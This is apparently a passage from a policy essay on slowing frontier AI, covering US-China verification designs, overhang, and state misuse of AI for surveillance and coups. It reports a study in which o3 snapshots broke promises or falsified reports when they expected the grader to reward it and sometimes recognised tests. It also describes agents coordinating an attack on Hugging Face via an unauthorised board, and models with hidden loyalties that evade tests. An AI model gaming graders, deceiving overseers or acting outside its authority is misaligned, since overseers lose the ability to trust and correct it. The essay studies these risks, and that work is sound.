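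If the AI Futures Project is right that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up once American companies stopped, nobody would build a model much beyond today's best for most of that year. People who mainly fear that AI will escape human control would get a delay of about a year, whichever country was ahead at the end of it, but those who mainly fear Chinese power would see the United States lose its lead for little in return.

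Many people fear both. Amodei, for example, wrote in his September essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. People like him think a slowdown is worthwhile as long as it uses up only part of the American lead, so they care a lot about exactly how many months that lead is.

Racing doesn't reliably protect the lead either. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign state, so China might steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built it. If companies slowed their research while improving their security, the United States might have a larger lead by the time models became most dangerous. This argument is plausible, but it depends on companies using the time to improve security, and a rule that only limited training would not require them to do so.

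There are other possible rivals besides China. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Chip export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, although it has changed the limits several times. In December 2025, for example, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The controls make room for a slowdown, though they were not designed to, because a country whose rivals are short of chips can slow down for longer before they catch up. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes extending the American lead to allow more time for managing the risks.

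Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's answer to the controls as a "fast follow" strategy. China expects to need ten years to catch up in making chips. Until then, it accepts having less computing power and tries to keep its models only one or two years behind by smuggling chips and copying American advances. Without smuggling and copying, it might be four or five years behind. Most current estimates put the gap at well under a year, so either copying has worked better or a shortage of chips matters less than the article suggests.

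The objection to export controls is that they intensify the rivalry that makes slowing down so hard. They give China a strong reason to build a chip industry that American inspectors can't monitor. They reward smuggling, and the untraceable hardware this leaves in circulation would make a later agreement harder to enforce. A shortage of chips also encourages Chinese engineers to find methods that need less compute, which would weaken any compute threshold in that agreement. And Beijing will find it harder to trust an American proposal to slow down together while Washington is withholding chips.

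Controls therefore help a country slow down alone more than they help it reach an agreement. The MIRI draft tries to address this by making access to chips a benefit of membership. Countries that joined could own and run AI chips under supervision, while export controls would keep chips from those that stayed out.

### How China answered the calls for pacing

When American company leaders called for a slowdown in September, China's government dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", as reported in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and serve nobody's interests.

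Amodei's essay had combined a call for restraint with a warning about a Chinese lead, and Guo objected to the confrontation, which is not quite the same as refusing to slow down. In the same month, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that both governments had expressed concern about the technology's risks. But Beijing didn't offer to slow its own companies, so there is little evidence that China would copy American restraint.

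Some senior Chinese scientists had gone further well before September. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed a statement with Western researchers in Beijing on "red lines" for AI. One red line was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Amodei now wants to prevent something similar, but scientists can't commit their government by signing a statement.

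China may have a more practical reason to agree. It is behind, so a deal that held both countries at the same level would be better than losing. The deal is less attractive to the United States because it is ahead, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up that lead.

### What two governments would have to check

Each government would check the other with mostly the same techniques it would use on its own companies, but those techniques would have to work even when the other state controls the territory and can hide things from inspectors.

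*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that other countries could join. The two would form an executive council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body under a director-general would run inspections. It could tighten a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

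Countries would search for existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence. The largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites would be 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in separate places would count as one cluster if the connection between them was faster than an ordinary internet line, so a developer couldn't escape the limit by spreading them across several buildings. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

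Medium-sized training runs would need approval and could use only methods on an agreed list. This would limit what developers can build and also help catch secret research, since an unlisted method would be a sign of it.

The council would also have to approve "challenge inspections", which are visits to sites where someone suspects cheating. If approval needed both members' consent, either might be able to block an inspection of its own territory. The draft therefore allows each side to check the other independently, using satellites and other intelligence. Each side could also learn something from the other's refusal of an inspection.

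The AI Futures Project published a rival design, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is a scenario showing what its writers think governments should do. In their recommended course, Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Executive summary*, a short guide to the plan, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and all training of new models stops while the two sides negotiate. Training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

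In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a contributor to the scenario explains that, to check compliance, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side could audit. Both would then raise the permitted level of capability at the same rate. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, similarly concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust, where computers could check sensitive records without revealing them.

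The cost seems modest. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate of less than $10 billion for the first hardware, plus 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what it was doing, and there would be no world regulator.

### The chips that inspectors miss

Plan A estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that both countries would hide the rest and use them for the most dangerous project they could manage, and calculates that such a project would still take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

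The missing 1.5% would be many more chips in the United States than in China. By Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned the equivalent of roughly 800,000 H100s, 1.5% of which is about 12,000. The five largest American owners had about 11 million, 1.5% of which is nearly 170,000. Both amounts are above the 10,000 chips that Barnett gives as a lower estimate for training a frontier model. China would therefore have more to fear from cheating than the United States would, and might insist on a stricter search.

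The decade also depends on algorithms, and Total Research Transparency would give a hidden project the best methods. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress too, but a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought it didn't go far enough, and wanted security clearances and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. Another commenter objected that if both governments had a very efficient method and the public didn't, each could use it without the other knowing. Restricting publication would also make it harder for outsiders to check a company's safety claims.

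### What happens if the deal collapses

Arms agreements often end early. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States left it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted longer, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. Astral Codex Ten cites both as reasons for Plan A to finish its work within a decade or two. The MIRI draft proposes a halt that could last for decades, which would require a much more durable agreement.

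The end of a deal could be more dangerous than never having had one, because both countries could put all their accumulated chips into frontier training at once, and capability might rise faster than ever before.

Plan A's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side would hold a kill switch for the other's new chips, or the two would put new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the agreement failed, each could destroy the other's machines without attacking its territory. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the implied comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. Nuclear deterrence is stable because enough weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. Data centres that are easy to destroy give each side a reason to strike or seize them first, perhaps because of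 a false alarm. He also objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests.

Friedman's criticism applies most strongly to the foreign data centres. A kill switch that destroyed both countries' new chips at the same time would give each country less to gain from acting first, though each would worry that the other had secretly disabled the switch on its own chips.

Scher and colleagues considered a more drastic protection, scrapping the existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need ten years or more to rebuild. They chose instead to keep the chips, so that people could go on using existing AI, and to rely on inspections and enforcement. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting another country's project, which could start a war if that country had nuclear weapons.

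### What governments have agreed so far

The existing arrangements are much weaker than either design. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026), *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

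An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, though it can't verify anything. It also resembles the first stage of the MIRI draft, which starts with transparency and confidence-building and adds restrictions later.

On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The agreement can do little about the race between the United States and China, the two leading countries, because neither is part of it.

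Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His deadline falls in November 2027, four months before OpenAI hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher.

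## Whether the time gained would improve alignment

Even if no rival undid a slowdown, it would achieve little if alignment researchers couldn't use the extra time. Regulation could give them that time by delaying dangerous models. It could also move people and computing power into alignment research, or forbid companies to release a model without evidence that it is safe, which would give them a commercial reason to fund the research. These aims can conflict, because a rule that limits companies' access to chips to gain time may also leave alignment researchers with fewer chips.

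### When delay is worth its cost

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) is the fullest recent analysis. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, wrote it in a personal capacity. He thinks safe development depends on three abilities: building more capable systems safely (safety progress), tracking and forecasting how dangerous a step would be (risk evaluation), and holding development back when safety requires it (capability restraint). Restraint only provides time for safety progress, and without good risk evaluation nobody knows when to start or stop restraining development.

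Delay could also lead to deaths that safe superintelligence might have prevented, whether from disease, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would remove both risks entirely, another year's delay is worthwhile for people alive today when it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, it is worthwhile when it lowers that chance by more than 0.1 points.

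If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and a year of research would remove a tenth of it, the gain is one percentage point, which passes both tests. If the chance is only 1%, removing a tenth of it gains 0.1 points, which barely breaks even on the easier test. Carlsmith discusses a similar model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumes that people have 40 years left on average and so puts the annual risk of death at 2.5%. On that figure, a year of research would have to remove a quarter of a 10% risk to break even. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high.

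In both models, the case for delay depends on how quickly research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Researchers will probably make the easiest discoveries first, so each further year of delay is likely to reduce the risk by less. Carlsmith therefore expects a few years of delay to be worthwhile, but objects to advocates who would require something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes.

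How much the extra time would improve safety also affects whether rivals have a reason to hold back. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a country believes there is a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country has good reason to race if its rival is racing. But if the rival is holding back, racing would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. The 10% figure depends on both countries using the time to make AI much safer. If their research achieved nothing, they would have far less reason to hold back together.

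Carlsmith worries mainly that restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage. He also thinks a badly run slowdown could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.

### What has changed since the 2023 debate

In 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate on pausing AI. Opponents of a pause argued that alignment researchers need to see a system misbehave, try a correction and find out whether it works. A pause would have left researchers with GPT-4, which the opponents thought already behaved fairly well. The opponents also argued that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose model to study and produced a lot of theory that achieved very little. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related objection, that safety work is best done just before somebody builds the dangerous system.

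Amodei writes that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 for much the same reason. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so by the same reasoning, researchers would now have something useful to do with the extra time.

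The point about feedback still holds, but it is now a weaker argument against slowing down. If development halted today, researchers would have agents to study that can work for hours and sometimes break out of their tests, whereas after a halt in 2023 they would have had GPT-4.

Two other premises now look weaker. The opponents expected AI to improve gradually unless a pause disrupted it, so that people could use each well-tested model to help align a slightly stronger one. New models still arrive in steps, but capability now grows much faster, so developers have less time to test each generation even without a pause. The opponents also assumed that no realistic pause would cover hardware. No government has adopted a pause that covers it, but the main designs from 2025 and 2026 track chips or control their supply.

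### What researchers can learn from current models

A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts its grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell the difference by watching the model.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, had a language model write thousands of fake memos, news articles and other documents. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite, and another copy on documents in which those preferences were reversed. They then compared how the copies behaved. If each copy did what it believed the grader wanted, the model was seeking reward.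 The team used training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might have suspected a test.

The researchers began with harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later snapshots sided more with the grader on average. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leaders.

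Next they tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

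The late snapshot broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. It became honest when it believed honesty would earn a high score. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced a similar pattern.

The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the released version of o3 had safety training that these snapshots lacked. The method also took a lot of trial and error, and a more capable model might notice that someone had altered its beliefs. But the team did check the method on two models with known aims, supplied by Redwood Research, another safety group. Redwood had trained them on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In the one based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 in the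 original. In the other, based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the shift was only 15 points, compared with 2 in the original.

These results also weaken another 2023 argument against a pause. Opponents had said that training would tend to remove a secret harmful aim, because training can adjust every parameter and such an aim wouldn't help a model win approval. But aiming to please the grader does help a model score well, so training can strengthen that aim even when developers don't want it. The study doesn't show that o3 had a secret plan to harm anyone.

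The early snapshot barely showed the problem, which supports the view that some failures appear only in more advanced models. However, OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and researchers were still making basic discoveries about it fifteen months later, so they don't seem to be running out of things to study. They also needed snapshots that OpenAI had never released, so for outsiders, lack of access may be a bigger obstacle than lack of a newer model.

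The attack on Hugging Face provided a different kind of evidence because nobody had designed it as an experiment. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the activity that led to the attack began in May, and the attack peaked between July 11 and 13. OpenAI then let two METR employees and a Redwood researcher investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

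One of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and thought it might be the last. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet. OpenAI says it now monitors its agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely.

The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies, and that it wants companies to record every incident and look for the motives behind the worst. Too few people have permission to investigate all this misbehaviour. A law could partly fix this by requiring companies to keep these records and admit investigators, even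 if it did not delay any models.

### How much time would be enough

Amodei sees great value in an extra year or two, but Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the research. *Stop AI now* objects that a pause by one country would last only a few months or years, though researchers "don't even know what we need to figure out". In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

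Even if Lifland is right, a short delay could be useful. By Carlsmith's test, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by about a percentage point, which is much easier than solving alignment. But a reduction that small would still leave a large risk.

The time needed also depends on who does the work. One participant in the 2023 debate compared alignment with the Apollo programme, which took about a million person-years. At the time of the debate, fewer than a thousand people worked on AI safety. If alignment were that hard, an extra year for a thousand people would supply a thousandth of the work. The comparison is loose, but it shows why Carlsmith emphasises having AI systems do alignment research, which would multiply the work done each year. Researchers would need models they could trust to do that work honestly.

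Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would instead use a pause to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that today's researchers are clever enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains, and he doubts that a pause could last that long, because better methods would let secret projects catch up. If those methods raise efficiency roughly threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take more than four. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain a year, the first would take one year and the second two. A pause would probably slow these gains, but a plan that needs decades still looks much less realistic than one that needs a few years.

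### Progress that builds up during a pause

While a government holds back large training runs, chips and better methods keep accumulating, so capability may jump once the pause ends. Critics call this an overhang.

A pause can harm alignment research. Suppose dangerous models would normally arrive in 18 months, and companies need three months after a pause to catch up to where they would otherwise have been. If a one-year pause began today, they would catch up by month 15 and still build dangerous models in month 18. The pause would have gained no time, and researchers would have had only six months, instead of 18, to study models better than today's.

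If the same pause began in month 15, it would hold companies just short of the danger point until month 27. Researchers would gain most of a year to work with the most informative models yet built. But once the pause ended, companies would make 15 months of ordinary progress in three months and go far past the danger point, with little chance to test anything along the way. At METR's latest doubling time, 15 months of progress is about an 18-fold increase in time horizon.

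Companies probably wouldn't catch up so completely. Each new model helps them raise money, and they learn from how customers use it. Chipmakers would have less reason to build new factories if they expected limits on training, although they plan factories years ahead and couldn't adjust quickly. AI also now does part of the research, so a company that can't build better models would find better methods more slowly.

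A government could reduce the jump further by raising the limit in stages and testing models at each stage. Carlsmith favours something like this over a single pause. Restrictions would continue at every level of capability, and developers could earn permission for the next step. A speed limit would also build up a smaller overhang than a pause because progress would continue. But the staged approach depends on politicians keeping to the schedule, and a future president could end a pause as abruptly as Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule.

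No one can reliably tell when month 15 has arrived, either. Barnett warns that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI while they wait for stronger evidence. Carlsmith's answer is to start "building the brakes" now. Governments could develop the means to slow AI without yet deciding to use them, then start a slowdown when researchers would learn most from it.

### Research needs chips as well as time

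The easiest pause to enforce would be bad for alignment research. Under the AI Futures Project's version, which reserves chips for serving customers, safety teams couldn't run training experiments for as long as the pause lasted. Such a pause would have prevented the reward-seeking study, which trained 36 versions of each o3 snapshot for the coding-style tests alone.

A cap on large training runs would have allowed the study. Each version was trained on about 20 million tokens. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that takes roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a thousandth of the level at which monitoring would start even under MIRI's strict proposal. Alignment researchers can learn a lot from small changes to large models, so a cap could block the next large model without stopping their work. A rule requiring official approval for each experiment could slow them badly, though, much as the FDA's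 approval process slowed new drugs.

A required safety share of compute would guarantee them chips, but it wouldn't provide experienced researchers, who take years to train.

Work on safety can also make models more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. It made models better at following instructions and therefore much more useful. Opponents of a pause concluded in 2023 that the two kinds of research are almost inseparable, so holding back one would hold back the other.

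That is too strong, because much of the research on detecting misbehaviour does little to make a model more capable. Where safety research does also improve capability, companies already have a commercial reason to do it, since customers don't want a coding assistant that fakes its results. They have less reason to fix a fault that customers won't notice, such as a model being honest only when it expects a grader to check, so regulation could add most there. A cap on training runs would also make it harder for companies to turn a useful discovery from safety research into a much stronger model straight away, though the discovery would add to the overhang.

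### Evidence as a condition of release

A government could create that incentive by stopping a company from going ahead until it shows that its model is safe. Carlsmith thinks a company that puts everyone's life at risk should have to convince a neutral outside body, with a case at least as detailed as those required for nuclear power or commercial flight. A company that couldn't do this would have nothing new to sell, which would give it a strong reason to pay for alignment research.

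The time gained might go only to research that satisfies the assessors. If they rely on a fixed set of tests, the company can train its model on similar ones until it passes. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may teach a reward-seeking model what graders want in those situations without changing its goal. The company's scores would then improve, giving the public a false sense of security. In some of the team's tests, models inferred that researchers were checking for reward-seeking and sided with the users because they expected graders to reward that.

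Reading a model's written reasoning helps but doesn't catch everything. The study cites Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader it never mentioned.

Failing a test is therefore stronger evidence than passing it. A model that seeks its grader's approval will try to pass, so OpenAI had good reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra when it fell short in alignment tests. A pass could mean the model is aligned or that it recognised the test. Regulators could make passes more informative by using tests the company hasn't seen, examining snapshots from throughout training, and investigating what models do outside tests. They would need evaluators inside the company for most of this.

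This would be harder under a treaty. Carlsmith points out that a convincing safety case may reveal how a company builds its models. Within one country, a regulator can keep those details from competitors. If American and Chinese officials assessed each other's models, each government would expect its secrets to leak to the other side and help any hidden project there. The two countries might find it easier to agree to stop than to agree that a model is safe enough for development to continue.

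Even within one country, changing the tests and weighing many kinds of evidence would take a lot of discretion. Lifland thinks disputed judgements about which models to block are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but he would rather the government made them than the companies.

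## What a state could do with powerful models, and why it matters how many hold them

People who want governments rather than companies to judge which models are safe also need to ask what governments might do with the models. Slowing frontier AI would not settle this question, because governments can already use existing models against their own people, and almost every proposed slowdown rule would leave those models running.

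### What counts as misuse

State misuse means a government using AI to repress people, escape legal limits or seize power. It does not include every government use that some people dislike. If a court has ordered someone to leave the country, immigration officers may lawfully use software to find their address. People who object to this mainly object to the immigration policy. It would be misuse if officers relied on the software to enter homes without the evidence the law requires, or used it to find people because they had criticised the president.

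Whether a use of AI is legal doesn't always determine whether it should be allowed. In February 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". A department spokesman called this "a simple, commonsense request", according to Common Dreams. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to drop two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. The US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a model can now combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

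The department's position has some merit, since voters choose governments but not AI companies. But legislators who allowed agencies to buy records probably didn't expect that anyone could read them all. A practical test is whether officials are bypassing a limit that legislators meant to impose, or targeting people for opposing those in power.

### Reading everyone's records

Governments have long held more records than their staff could read. Tax offices, benefit agencies and vehicle registries each hold a little information about nearly everyone, and data brokers sell much of the rest. A language model can read these records together and infer where people sleep, whom they meet and what they believe, for a whole population instead of a few suspects.

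A rough calculation shows how much less human labor a government would need to read files on its whole population. Suppose it has 100,000 tokens of text, about 75,000 words, on each of 340 million people. At 250 words a minute, an analyst would need five hours per file, and reading them all would take about 850,000 working years. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the whole population. Ten thousand H100s could do that in about eight days. The model would make mistakes, but they might not deter a government that mainly wanted to frighten people.

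The best-documented recent examples of governments combining records come from US immigration enforcement. In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described a tool that the data company Palantir was developing for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The tool fills a map with people ICE might deport, shows a dossier on each, and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* adds that the tool uses generative AI to extract information from records and warrants, and that some of its data comes from the health department.

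*From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, describes ELITE in milder terms, as a source of "normalized address data" that shouldn't be the main basis for any legally significant decision. That description keeps the tool out of the "high impact" category, which has stricter oversight. But an officer's sworn testimony indicates that ICE also uses ELITE to find "target rich" areas where many possible immigrants live.

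ICE gets data from other agencies and from brokers. The campaign group No Tech for ICE reports in *ICEs Top 10 Surveillance Technologies* (2026) that a second Palantir system, ImmigrationOS, combines Social Security files, tax data and licence-plate readings. In *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, Cox (2026) found records indicating that ICE also wants to put a commercial broker's data into a Palantir system. People gave much of this information to the government to pay taxes or claim benefits, and had no reason to expect immigration officers to search it.

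Basic safeguards also seem to have failed. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that new staff could use ELITE before they had passed background checks, and that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment. ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told Congress in February that "there is no database that's tracking United States citizens" (quoted in a letter to the agency from Rep. Goldman's office, 2026). A tool that searches many existing databases might be consistent with that denial, because it wouldn't need a new one.

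Mass analysis for law enforcement is therefore already happening. These reports don't show the US government using models to look for political opponents, and much of what the tools do is ordinary data matching. But an agency that has combined the records to find one group of people could search for another group without building much more.

### Automated policing and censorship

Software can also influence whom officers stop and which homes they enter. Law enforcement was DHS's most common use of AI in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop reported that the department's inventory lists commercial language models that help sort incoming tips.

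Officers who have scores for a whole batch of addresses can be tempted to skip the evidence about each one. In the United States, a search warrant requires probable cause about a particular person or place. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* points out that a likelihood score doesn't by itself establish that someone is at an address. If officers raided 1,000 homes that each had an accurate score of 90%, about 100 would be the wrong homes. The public has little information about ELITE's accuracy, so ICE's real error rate could be much lower or higher.

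Agents also identify people in the street with Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that agents have used the database behind it while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, cites a government document indicating that people can't opt out and that ICE keeps their data for 15 years, even if they are citizens. The app has misidentified at least one person. Whether agents misused it on protesters depends partly on why they detained them. But people who expect the government to keep their face scans for 15 years may stay away from lawful protests.

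Censorship, like surveillance, has required a lot of labour. People use puns and code to get past simple filters for banned words, so censors have needed many human readers. A language model can judge what a post means. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a system that used a language model to flag politically sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police. TechCrunch could not identify who had built the system.

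If people get most of their information through AI assistants, a government could shape the answers instead of deleting posts. Chinese chatbots already avoid discussing the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, but users can notice that. A subtle bias towards the government across hundreds of smaller questions would be much harder to detect. Such hidden steering by a state is still mostly a forecast.

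### Forces that do not refuse

Repression also depends on people to carry it out, and they sometimes refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

Amodei worries that a government could entrench itself with a fully automated drone army, which could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to reject. This remains a forecast. Soldiers in Ukraine use partly autonomous weapons, but Amodei said in February that frontier models weren't reliable enough to run fully autonomous ones. A government would also need a very large number of machines to replace its soldiers and police.

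Office work could change sooner. Governments rely on clerks, analysts and lawyers to turn an order into a list of names, and any of them can object. Models can do much of this work without a robot army.

AI needn't be more obedient than people. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, and a model that reliably refused unlawful orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened junior official. But whoever controls the model's parameters can cheaply train it to stop refusing.

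### The same order in two agencies

Suppose a minister tells a domestic security agency to open a file on everyone who attended anti-government protests in the past year, and to rank them by how likely they are to organise another. If half a million people attended and each file took five hours, the job would occupy 1,250 analysts for a year. The model in the earlier calculation could do it with about 10²² FLOP, or roughly a week on 16 H100s.

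| Stage | Human agency | Automated agency |
|---|---|---|
| Getting resources | Has to hire or reassign 1,250 analysts, which auditors and legislators may notice | Needs chips that cost about $500,000 in 2025, if it doesn't already have them |
| Passing on the order | Goes through several levels of managers and probably a lawyer | One official can enter it |
| Doing the work | Any analyst can refuse, stall or leave names out | The model refuses only if its training makes it refuse |
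| Keeping it secret | Over a thousand people know | A handful of people know |
| Stopping it | A court has months to intervene | The list may exist before anyone can ask a court |
| Investigating later | Many people can testify | Investigators depend on logs, if the agency kept them |

Secrecy may be the biggest difference. If each person involved had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the programme, and they acted independently, the chance that at least one of 1,250 analysts would do so is

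1 − 0.999¹²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.71

With five people, it is about 0.5%. Real analysts influence one another, and an agency can select loyal ones, so the first figure is probably too high. Even so, automation removes most of the people who might have objected.

Some checks would remain. The order would be just as illegal, a court could forbid the agency to use the list, and officers would still have to make any arrests. A complete log that officials couldn't alter might be better evidence than witnesses' memories, but someone would have to require the agency to keep one.

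Restrictions on frontier training would not stop the agency in this example, because it could use a model that already exists. Even MIRI's strict draft treaty would leave a cluster of 16 H100s unmonitored.

### How a few people could seize power

The most extreme misuse would be a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that once AI is broadly more capable than people, a very small group, or perhaps one person, could seize power even in an established democracy. It describes three changes that would make this easier.

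First, leaders would no longer need other people's cooperation. Someone planning a coup today needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the country running. If AI systems did those jobs and were loyal to one person, that person could act without persuading anyone else. A head of state would be best placed to do this, since he could gradually replace staff with AI and present each replacement as a way to save money.

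The second route is hidden loyalty. Someone with control over training could build a model that behaves normally in every test but secretly serves them. Once the army or the government adopted the model, it could act on that person's behalf. If it also helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. This route suits a company executive or a senior engineer, who may have no army but could influence the systems an army buys.

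The third is exclusive access. A few people at a company or in government might be the only ones with AI that is superhuman at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. They could use it to gain influence step by step, perhaps legally at first, until they were strong enough to ignore the law.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, and all three routes in their full form depend on AI that doesn't exist yet. No deployed frontier model is known to have a hidden loyalty to its makers. But the idea is technically plausible, because good behaviour in a test can hide a different aim, as Højmark and colleagues found with o3. A developer could hide a loyalty by training a model to behave well whenever it was likely to be under test.

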